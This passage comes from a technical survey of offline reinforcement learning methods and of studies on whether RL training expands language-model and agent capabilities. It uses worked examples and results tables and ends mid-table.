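Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced, takes the maximum only over actions that resemble the recorded ones. The later Atari study adapted it to systems that choose from a list. It fits a model G(a|s) of how often each action occurs in the data, and admits an action only if

G(a|s) / max G(â|s) > τ, with the maximum taken over all actions â.

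Suppose the drivers at a junction turned left 60 percent of the time, went forward 30 percent, turned right 8 percent and reversed 2 percent. Dividing each frequency by the largest gives ratios of 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0.03, so with a threshold of 0.3, BCQ considers only turning left and going forward. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. BCQ discards rare actions even when they are good. If reversing was the best choice at this junction, the 2 percent of drivers who did it would have no influence on the policy.

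Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ keeps the policy too close to the recorded behaviour. If the drivers had chosen at random, a policy that had to choose each action as often as they did would also act at random, even if the best action was clear from the recordings. Their method, BEAR, forbids any action that the drivers chose with a probability below ε and lets the policy choose freely among the rest. Lowering ε allows more potentially good actions, but also more actions with unreliable estimates. In their tests, BEAR outperformed BCQ when the recordings came from a mediocre controller.

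Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), keeps every action available but lowers the estimates of those with little data behind them. It adds a penalty to the training objective, averaged over the recorded steps:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all actions a′. The logarithm is close to the largest estimate. If the recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an untried one has 9, the logarithm is 9.02 and the penalty is 4.02α. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the 9 and raising the 5.

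CQL's results depend heavily on α, the strength of its penalty. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) tried values from 0.1 to 5 in a simulated pricing task and settled on 0.1, because larger values made the policy copy the recorded behaviour in most situations. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) got the most successes in a task with simulated cubes at α = 10, although the policy stayed closest to the data at α = 2. Success fell at values above 10. They suggest that when the penalty is too strong, the estimates differ too little to separate good actions from bad ones.

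Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of untried actions during value training. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) describes, it relies on a statistic called an expectile, a kind of lopsided average. For each situation, IQL fits a value V(s) to the estimates of the recorded actions by minimising

|η − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. IQL then uses V(s′) in place of the maximum in the Q-learning update. Setting η above 0.5 gives more weight to actions worth more than V(s), which pulls V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V(s) equals 10η, so it is 5 at η = 0.5 and 9 at η = 0.9.

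The best η varies with the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls tuning it a key challenge when the designer cannot try the policy out. Lin and colleagues suspect that IQL's values also fail to account for rare good outcomes in long tasks. Their results on this are mixed. When they used the same method to choose actions from both sets of values, IQL's beat plain Q-learning's in four of six environments.

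Rawat compared all of these methods except BEAR on the pricing task, in which a retailer has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items at one of ten prices. Each method learned from 500 recorded selling seasons. The table gives the average return as a percentage of the best possible.

| Method | Mostly sensible recorded prices | Mostly random recorded prices |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a repair | 24.7 | 17–27 |
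| BCQ | 92.0 | 25.6 |
| CQL | 92.6 | about 92 |
| IQL | 91.8 | about 92 |
| Behaviour cloning | 96.8 | 95–97 |

BCQ failed on the random prices because nearly every price passed its threshold, so it had no protection. Cloning did better because the recorded pricing rule was already close to the best one, so there was little to gain by departing from it. The gap between CQL or IQL and the unrepaired method probably overstates what the repairs achieved, because Rawat deliberately ran the unrepaired version without a target network (a slowly updated copy of the estimates that steadies training) but gave one to CQL and IQL.

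### New routes from recorded steps

A policy limited to recorded actions can still do better than every recorded driver. Suppose one driver went from the charger to a junction in 2 minutes, then took a slow road to the loading bay in 8. Another reached the same junction from the gate in 7 minutes, then took a fast road to the bay in 3. Both trips took 10 minutes. Q-learning restricted to recorded actions values the junction by its fastest recorded continuation, 3 minutes, and uses that value to calculate the best time from the charger. The resulting policy drives from the charger to the bay in 5 minutes, a trip no driver made, although the recordings contain every step. A cloned policy that knew only its current position would take each road half the time and average 7.5 minutes.

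Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proved that in a deterministic environment with finitely many situations, batch-constrained Q-learning does at least as well as the recorded policy from any recorded situation. It can combine parts of different recorded trips only if those trips share a situation. A robot's camera may never produce exactly the same image twice, so its network has to treat two slightly different views of a junction as the same place. Whether the network does so depends partly on its inductive bias.

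Now suppose a side door offers a 1-minute route from the charger to the bay, but no driver ever used it. No combination of recorded steps includes the door, so a policy limited to recorded actions will never use it.

Rawat works through a similar case in which the owner of a vehicle can keep or replace its engine, which has either low or high mileage. The log contains 40 records of each combination of mileage and action, except replacing at high mileage, for which it has none. The following table gives the values at high mileage.

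| Action at high mileage | True value | Estimate without a repair | CQL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the engine | 4.08 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Replace the engine | 4.31 | 0.00 | −2.78 |

Replacing the engine is the better choice, but both methods keep it. CQL's estimate for the missing action is even further from the truth than the unrepaired estimate. CQL's caution is wrong here but would have been right if replacement had been disastrous, and the log contains no data that could distinguish the two cases.

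Missing data does less harm if the best policy does not need it. Rawat describes a proof by Jin and colleagues that a suitably cautious method's loss depends only on how well the data cover the steps the best policy would take. The bound on this loss shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records of those steps halve it. But Zanette proved that in some tasks with H successive choices, an offline learner needs on the order of 2ᴴ records unless its data reach every situation, while a learner that can experiment needs a manageable number of attempts. With 20 choices, 2ᴴ is about a million.

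### Unfamiliar situations at test time

The four repairs were designed for untried actions in recorded situations, but a robot in use also reaches situations missing from the recordings. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) list three ways this happens: the policy takes an untried action, the environment behaves randomly, or something such as wind or a person disturbs the robot.

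Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that a policy's behaviour in situations outside its training data often limits performance more than inaccurate value estimates do. They trained policies offline on six simulated tasks, then let them continue learning by acting. Throughout, they measured each policy's error as the distance between its actions and those of a near-optimal expert. In many of the tasks, this error stayed flat in recorded situations, including those held back from training, and fell only in situations the policy reached itself. The error in those situations also predicted performance best. This supports the claim that policies trained on fixed data act well near their data and become less reliable beyond it. Distance from an expert's action is an imperfect measure, because a small difference can harm performance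 more than a large one.

Across 7,744 training runs, performance often depended more on how a method turned value estimates into a policy than on how it learned the values. One exception was a large maze with rare rewards and long routes, where learning accurate values was the harder part.

Park and colleagues tested two ways to improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Adding noise to an expert's actions while recording made the actions worse but took the expert into more situations, and the resulting policies generally performed better. They also adjusted each action while the policy was running:

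a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a).

One method moves a trained system's chosen action a small step in the direction that raises the action's estimated value. It improved results on many tasks with no further training, but it relies on value estimates that may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

Mao and colleagues instead train the policy to return to familiar situations. Their method, SCAS, adds random noise to recorded situations and teaches the policy to choose actions that lead back to high-value recorded ones. SCAS uses a learned model to predict what each action will do, so unlike DAgger, it doesn't need a demonstrator to show how to recover. On a simulated running robot, policies trained with CQL and another standard method drifted into very low-value situations outside the data, while the SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within it. SCAS also coped better with disturbances, but it works only if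 its learned model is accurate slightly outside the data.

Later studies test parts of Park and colleagues' account. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) fine-tunes a policy while it is in use, on the recordings most relevant to its current goal. This improved performance significantly without new data, so the original training had not made full use of the recordings.

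Lin and colleagues tested the step from values to actions. A cloned policy proposes several actions, and separately trained value estimates pick one. With IQL's values, this raised average success across 30 simulated tasks from 47.9 to 68.5 percent. On the cube task, the number of proposals had a large effect:

| Proposed actions | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 77.1 |
| 8 | 69.3 |
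| 32 | 62.4 |

With a few proposals, the system can use its value estimates to choose among them. Lin and colleagues attribute the later decline to the growing number of unusual actions among the proposals, some of which have inflated value estimates. Their results support Park and colleagues' view that how a system turns values into actions is important, but they did not measure familiar and unfamiliar situations separately. They also note that the cloned policy limits performance, because the system cannot select a good action that the policy never proposes.

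Earlier work found that classical offline methods fail in new environments. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that two cautious methods can use recordings from several training environments to find a near-optimal policy for new ones.

Cautious value estimates can still hurt transfer if the caution is uneven. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for the centre of a circle. Its shoulder sat at one of four points on the circle in training and could be anywhere on the circle in testing. Rotating the whole scene does not change which action is best. When the value estimates were too low by the same amounts at all four points, the arm performed close to optimally in new positions, even when the underestimates were about ten times the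 largest possible return. When the underestimates differed between points, performance fell as the underestimates grew.

If drivers often used one aisle and rarely used an identical one, the recordings cover the two unevenly, and a cautious method may undervalue the same action in the second aisle. Weltevrede and colleagues got the best results by training the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of each scene, which worked better than adding the copies to the training data. The designer must know in advance, however, that rotation makes no difference.

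## Does reinforcement learning take a model beyond what it could already do?

Unlike an offline learner, a system that learns by acting can test actions missing from its recorded data, but what its policy already tends to do limits what it can discover. If the warehouse robot reversed out of a blocked aisle and earned a reward of 10, training would make reversing there more likely. A policy that reverses only once in 10,000 attempts would rarely earn that reward, though, so training would seldom reinforce reversing.

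Researchers have studied this limit closely in language models, because a model can attempt the same maths problem hundreds of times and a program can check every answer. Here, the problem is the situation and the complete response is the action. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds correct responses that were missing from the base model's learned action set, or only increases how often the model gives correct responses that the base model already produced.

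### Why a problem with no correct attempts gives no signal

In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of responses to each problem. A checking program gives each response a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each response then gets an advantage, which in its simplest form is its reward minus the group's average. Training changes the weights in the direction

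Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ|q),

where q is the problem, oᵢ is the i-th response and Aᵢ is its advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are wrong, the average and every advantage are 0, so the whole sum is 0. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) derives this result for GRPO, leaving aside a term that some versions add to keep the model close to its starting point. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same result for three other methods, including MaxRL, which it introduces. MaxRL gives more weight to hard problems, and in tests on mazes and school maths, more training problems kept getting at least one correct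 response than with two rival methods, but it still learns nothing from a problem whose responses are all wrong.

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 57 percent chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.08 percent, so training would need more than 1,000 groups, on average, to get one that contains a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore give no signal. However, training on other problems changes the model's weights and may raise its success rate on a problem it almost never solves.

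### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for the robot that rarely reverses. With a success rate of 1 percent, pass@1 is 1 percent but pass@100 is about 63 percent. Researchers do not know p, so they sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k responses drawn from the n would include a correct one:

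1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four responses is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate is 50 percent.

The choice of k works like the threshold ε in the definition of a learned action set. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is only 2.5 percent, so all 256 attempts will usually fail and the problem will appear unsolvable.

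Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 30 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. After training, the model solves the easier one 90 percent of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k (%) | Trained model, average pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
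| 10 | 58 | 50 |
| 100 | 93 | 50 |

The trained model is nearly three times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it somewhere between four and ten.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), but also Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, with k reaching 1,024. On every benchmark, the trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

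The gap also widened during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

A model with hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Of the 25 hardest school maths problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Programming gives a stronger check, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance, and there too the base model overtook the trained model when both had enough attempts. In a further check on only two problems, the trained model's responses were among those that the base model was most likely to write.

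Yue and colleagues tested several explanations for the loss at large k. The trained models' responses were less varied, but sampling them with more randomness did not close the gap. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly but did not close it either. Six training algorithms performed about equally well, and all left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Training had therefore not yet made the model reliable at most of what the base model could occasionally do.

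Distillation, a form of behaviour cloning that trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base at every k. The smaller model does not have to find a correct solution before learning from it, because its training data already contains the larger model's solutions, which cover more than it could have produced alone.

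In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that popular maths benchmarks cannot reveal new abilities, because base models already solve nearly all the problems in them within 1,024 attempts. They collected high-school-level problems that common open models with up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve in that many attempts. Two models trained by reinforcement learning also did poorly on these problems.

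### Changing a few words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in a response the improvement arises. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Pass@1 rose from 10.3 to 19.8 percent, while pass@256 barely changed, going from 61.6 to 61.4 percent.

They then had the base model write responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4 percent of the text and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent. But adding "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's pauses to check its work, lowered accuracy. The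 trained model's advantage came largely from making particular choices at the right points.

The combination of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, 6.1 points more than the trained model and 5.9 points more than the base model, though the difference from the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices can therefore help with problems it fails to solve by itself. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that training created solutions unavailable to the base model, since a limited number of attempts cannot reveal everything a model can write.

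### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can fail a problem because it runs out of space before giving an answer. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this failure from others in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each had started from a model that already wrote out long reasoning, and Yang compared the two on physics and maths problems, with eight attempts per problem and a fixed limit on length. The study divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

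- **Finishing** is the gain from giving an answer before the limit more often.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often once the model has finished.
- **Reach** is the gain on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Suppose a base model finishes 50 percent of its attempts and gets 60 percent of those right, for a score of 30 percent. After training, it finishes 80 percent and gets 65 percent of those right, for a score of 52 percent. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for 19.5 points of the 22-point gain (0.30 × 0.65), and reliability accounts for the other 2.5 (0.50 × 0.05).

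At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change. Much of this gain disappeared when the base models had more tokens to use. On the problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the base models' score rose from 44 to 80 percent when they had 64,000 tokens, above the 68 percent the trained models scored with 4,000. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained at limits long enough for their base models to finish at least 93 percent of the time, and all sixteen became more reliable on physics problems.

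Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Subtracting the problems that only the base model solved is important because a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem 10 percent of the time, it will fail all eight attempts 43 percent of the time. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, the trained models solved 128 physics problems that their base models failed in every attempt, while the base models solved 153 that the trained models failed in every attempt. These totals count each pair of models separately.

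Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The table shows the results for the 121 cases from the tests at 16,000 tokens.

| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The base model solved the problem within 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models wrote new responses | 22 |
| The base model's answer differed only in form | 9 |
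| The new solution held up | 3 |

The other 23 cases came from tests at the length limits used in training, and two of those held up, although Yang read them without sampling more responses. In total, 5 of the 144 apparent new solutions (3.5 percent) held up.

Reach excludes problems that the base model never solved if it left any attempts unfinished. These problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gains. The main physics set also contained only problems that another untrained model could sometimes solve, which limited how much reach the study could find. On 671 physics problems selected without this filter, reach was still at most 1.8 points.

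In a separate experiment, Yang used hints, a teacher's solutions and other aids during reinforcement learning to try to teach an 8-billion-parameter model physics knowledge it lacked. Yang could measure the effects of four aids, and none clearly improved performance on new problems beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10 to 28 percent but did not help with 293 other hard problems. The runs lasted no more than 60 updates, so they provide little evidence about longer training.

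### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Longer training gives the model more chances to find rare successes, and reinforcing each one may help it solve harder problems.

Yang's tests included ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps, and the results give this account some support. ProRL v2 produced two of the five new physics solutions that held up. It also solved, in at least half of its attempts, three problems that its base model got wrong every time, and no problem showed the reverse pattern. Counting unfinished attempts as failures would put its reach at 6.7 points, the only figure clearly above 2. But at its own length limit, its whole measured gain in physics came from finishing more of its attempts. Across the released models, the number of training steps also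 hardly predicted reach.

Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, a model from the original ProRL work, did poorly on *MATH-Beyond*. The benchmark consists of problems chosen because similar models fail them, so the result is evidence against the training having greatly expanded the model's ability to solve very hard problems. It does not rule out a smaller improvement on other problems.

### Combining known steps

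Reinforcement learning may also make a problem solvable without rewarding any attempt at it. If a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. The model is rewarded often when it trains on the steps separately. If this training raises its success rate on each step to 70 percent, it completes the whole task with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 percent.

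Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented systems of symbols, including a simplified cipher machine and a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent reached a success rate of at least 12.5 percent after training, and those tasks averaged about 60 percent. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps.

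Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3/128, or 2.3 percent, by the rule of three (a standard approximation for a 95 percent upper limit after no successes). In the five-step example, a model with a success rate of 0.24 percent has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts. The ability is therefore not new if the definition allows unlimited attempts, although the task has gone from practically impossible to routine for a user who is limited to eight.

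This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding. Yue and colleagues tested the models on problems much like those used in training, and the models lost some rare solutions as common ones became more likely. Wang and colleagues trained on the parts and tested on combinations, so improvements in the parts multiplied. Their training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered. For the warehouse robot, practising on wet floors and ramps separately could make wet ramps manageable, provided that a wet ramp requires only those two skills combined.

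### Search agents

Some tasks require information that the model can get only by acting. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director's name and then use it in another search. An agent limited to one search cannot do this, however many times it tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction.

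The experiment compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on the same 200 search questions. One learned by reinforcement learning, and the other imitated scripted demonstrations that contained the correct searches. For each type of problem, the table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where search was available, the models could use up to five rounds of it.

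| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five chained problems that it couldn't solve before, and it lost the ability to solve one, whereas imitation gained three and lost seven. The curves of success rate against number of attempts also crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. The base model was slightly better on a single attempt, at 36.3 against 33.5 percent, but the model trained by reinforcement learning was ahead from about four attempts onward, and its lead grew with more attempts.

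A difference this small is weak evidence of a new ability. If each of the six problems that changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 percent of the time. Results also varied on the maths problems, even though neither version trained on maths, which suggests noise. After reinforcement learning, the model solved three that it had previously failed and failed three that it had previously solved. A copy of the model saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 chained problems, only one more than the base model.

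Sixty-four failed attempts also cannot show that a model was previously unable to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64 attempts. To rule out success rates above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, Zhai and colleagues would have needed about 3,000 failed attempts on each problem.

The comparison between the two training methods is more convincing. The model could solve nine chained problems only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time under the same assumption. The difference may come from how much variety each method kept in the model's searches. In 64 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 40 different search sequences, the version trained by reinforcement learning 46, and the imitator 15. This result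 is consistent with the success of distillation in Yue and colleagues' study, because the demonstrations here were few and followed a fixed script, whereas the distilled model had learned from a stronger model's full written reasoning.

When Zhai and colleagues read the responses to the five newly solvable problems, they found that the base model usually retrieved the right first fact but failed to use it properly in the next search. The trained model made nearly the same first search but used the result better. Even in this more favourable study, they conclude that reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies that the base model already had.

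### How reward can remove actions

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026) that rewarding a model on some tasks can destroy its performance on others that require the same skill. They took easy multiple-choice science questions and put one of six labels, A to F, in front of each. The label had no bearing on the answer.

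They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, to imitate a mixture of 20 policies. Each policy answered questions with three of the labels correctly and refused those with the other three, and the 20 policies covered every possible choice of three labels. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, D and F, rewarding correct answers. If the three labels are equally common, the policies differ in how many training questions they answer:

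| Labels among A, D and F that the policy answers | Number of policies | Share of training questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | All |
| 2 | 9 | Two-thirds |
| 1 | 9 | One-third |
| 0 | 1 | None |

Only one policy answers every training question, and it refuses every question labelled B, C or E. Training raised that policy's probability to nearly 1. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent on A, D and F and fell to zero on B, C and E. The model still had the knowledge to answer B, C and E, since the underlying questions were of the same kind. But answering was no longer in its learned action set for those labels, even though training had never rewarded or penalized its responses to them.

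A simpler version with two labels and two policies gave the same result in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the link between answering and refusing into the model, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises in ordinary training. A developer who tested only the rewarded tasks would have seen steady improvement.

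### What remains unsettled about frontier models

All of these studies used open models of modest size, with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly 8 billion or fewer. Their training was short by the standards of leading developers, and most of it used problems that the model answers in a single response, with no chance to act and observe the result.

Yang's results don't settle whether reach grows with model size. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach on physics than any smaller model. Part of that reach came from strict marking. When a more lenient judge marked the answers, the 32-billion-parameter model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4.

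A larger base model may also produce many more correct solutions just often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce them. Long training could then proceed in stages, with success on easier problems making harder ones solvable often enough to earn rewards. The final model might solve problems that the original base model would practically never solve, even though each stage only strengthened something the model could already occasionally do. None of these experiments ran long enough, or used large enough models, to show how far this process can go.

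Frontier systems have produced new mathematical proofs, and training in one environment may carry over to another. A later section discusses both. A new proof alone is not enough to show that reinforcement learning made it possible, because the base model might have found it given enough attempts. Testing this would require running the base and trained models thousands of times on the same problems, with the same tools and length limits.

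## Why does adding actions not remove the limit?

Suppose the company fits its warehouse robot with a lifting fork and adds "lift" to the five existing commands. This enlarges the action space, but the recordings were made before the fork was fitted, so they contain no outcomes for lifting. Sachdeva and colleagues call this deficient support.

The engineers also have to give the network a sixth output and choose its starting score without any data. The policy calculates each command's probability by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of all six exponentials. Suppose the robot faces an obstacle and scores each of its five old commands at 0. If "lift" starts at −10, the robot chooses it about once in 110,000 decisions, so lifting stays outside the learned action set. If "lift" starts at 0, the robot chooses it 17 percent of the time, whether the obstacle is a pallet or a wall.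 Lifting then passes the threshold for the learned action set, but the robot still has no information about when to lift.

### How the number of plans grows

Adding ten actions to an original ten raises the number of possible five-step plans from 10⁵ = 100,000 to 20⁵ = 3.2 million. The old data can contain outcomes only for plans made entirely of the original actions, so at least 3.1 million plans, or 97 percent, include a step whose result is not in the data. Each extra step halves the share of plans that use only the original actions.

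| Steps in the plan | Plans with 10 actions | Plans with 20 actions | Share using only the old 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10.2 trillion | 0.1 |

Untried actions also worsen Q-learning's overestimation. With fourteen unrecorded commands instead of the four in the earlier example, the chance that at least one estimate is too high rises from 15 in 16 to above 99.99 percent.

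The count exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because a trained policy does not test every plan, and most plans are pointless, such as raising the fork five times in a row. A new action can also make a task easier by shortening the plan. If one new command does the work of three of the five steps, the robot needs only a three-step plan, and eleven actions allow 1,331 of those. A robot that tried plans at random would find the right one about 75 times sooner than before. But a trained policy that almost never issues the new command would gain little from it.

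### New actions and misread situations

Some failures happen even when the system has the actions it needs. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant whose user asks it to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing, and the assistant orders everything in the cart. It already had commands for viewing and filtering the cart, so a new checkout command would not have prevented the mistake.

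They examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in each of two test environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and AppWorld simulates everyday applications such as email and shopping.

| Reason for the failure | ALFWorld runs | AppWorld runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooked information it had already received | 20 | 10 |
| The model never gathered the information | 8 | 11 |
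| Other | 2 | 9 |

In one AppWorld failure, the user wanted a payment card deleted from every application. The model deleted it from one and never checked the others. The samples are small, and another language model assigned the AppWorld labels, so the proportions are rough.

Jiang and colleagues then improved the agent without giving it any new commands for changing its environment. They told it to explore before acting, and they added a second model that checks each proposed change against earlier results and looks up missing facts. GPT-5-mini's success rate on AppWorld's harder tasks rose from 42.0 to 62.6 percent. Extra computation alone probably does not explain the gain, because when GPT-5-mini used extra computation to review its own proposed changes instead, its success rate on the easier tasks fell from 63.7 to 60.1 percent.

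### What happens when the tools change

In the OpenAgent study (ICML 2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues tested how trained agents cope with changed tools. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turned a place's name into its coordinates, another turned coordinates into a phone number, and a third turned a phone number into a name. To find a location from a phone number, the model therefore had to look up the name first. Other tools calculated distances and ticket prices.

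The researchers trained two copies of the model on 6,050 problems that took one to six steps. One copy imitated worked solutions. The other was trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, with 80 percent of its reward based on the right answer and 20 percent on the right format. The 880 test problems used different places, and random strings replaced the names so that the model could not answer from memory.

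The table shows accuracy at the end of training. Where the researchers changed several tools one at a time, the figure is the average.

| Change at test time | Untrained model (%) | Imitation (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 82 | 91 |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 27 | 79 | 90 |
| Small addition to the tool's name | 29 | 77 | 91 |
| Name replaced by a random code | 22 | 65 | 86 |
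| Familiar name given a new meaning | 21 | 50 | 69 |
| Discount rule changed | 29 | 73 | 92 |
| Composite tool added | 29 | 81 | 90 |
| Dependencies reversed | 20 | 40 | 44 |

The imitation-trained copy depended heavily on tool names, even though renaming a tool does not change what it does and the agent could still read the tool's description. Inserting a stray "1" into the name of the adult-ticket tool reduced that copy's accuracy to 67 percent, while the other copy stayed at 91 percent.

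Lv and colleagues argue that imitation ties a type of question to a tool's name, whereas reinforcement learning penalises wrong calls, which pushes the model to read the descriptions. The first claim fits the earlier evidence on copied cues, since a policy can match every demonstration by producing the usual name. The second is less certain, because the names also stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning, so the model could have earned its rewards without reading the descriptions. Reinforcement learning may instead have changed the original model less than imitation did, leaving more of its reading ability intact.

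**Familiar names with new meanings.** In a harder test, a familiar tool kept its name but got a new function, and a tool with a new name took on the old function. For example, the distance tool's description now said that it only returned the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. The imitation-trained copy and the copy trained by reinforcement learning both lost accuracy, and the imitation-trained copy lost more. Imitation had also made the model worse at avoiding a tool that no longer did what was needed. The imitation-trained copy called the adult-ticket tool's old name about 15 times as often as the untrained model did and five times as often as the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

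The researchers also changed the discount in the ticket tools' descriptions, for example from half the full price to a tenth. The copy trained with reinforcement learning followed the new rule, but the imitation-trained copy often went back to the old one, even right after stating the new one correctly. In one answer, it divided 18.8 by 0.1 and got 94 instead of 188. The old rule for child tickets would have given 94.

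Lv and colleagues then added composite tools that did two steps at once, such as turning a name directly into a phone number. The next table gives their measure of how often each version called the new tool.

| Composite tool | Untrained model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
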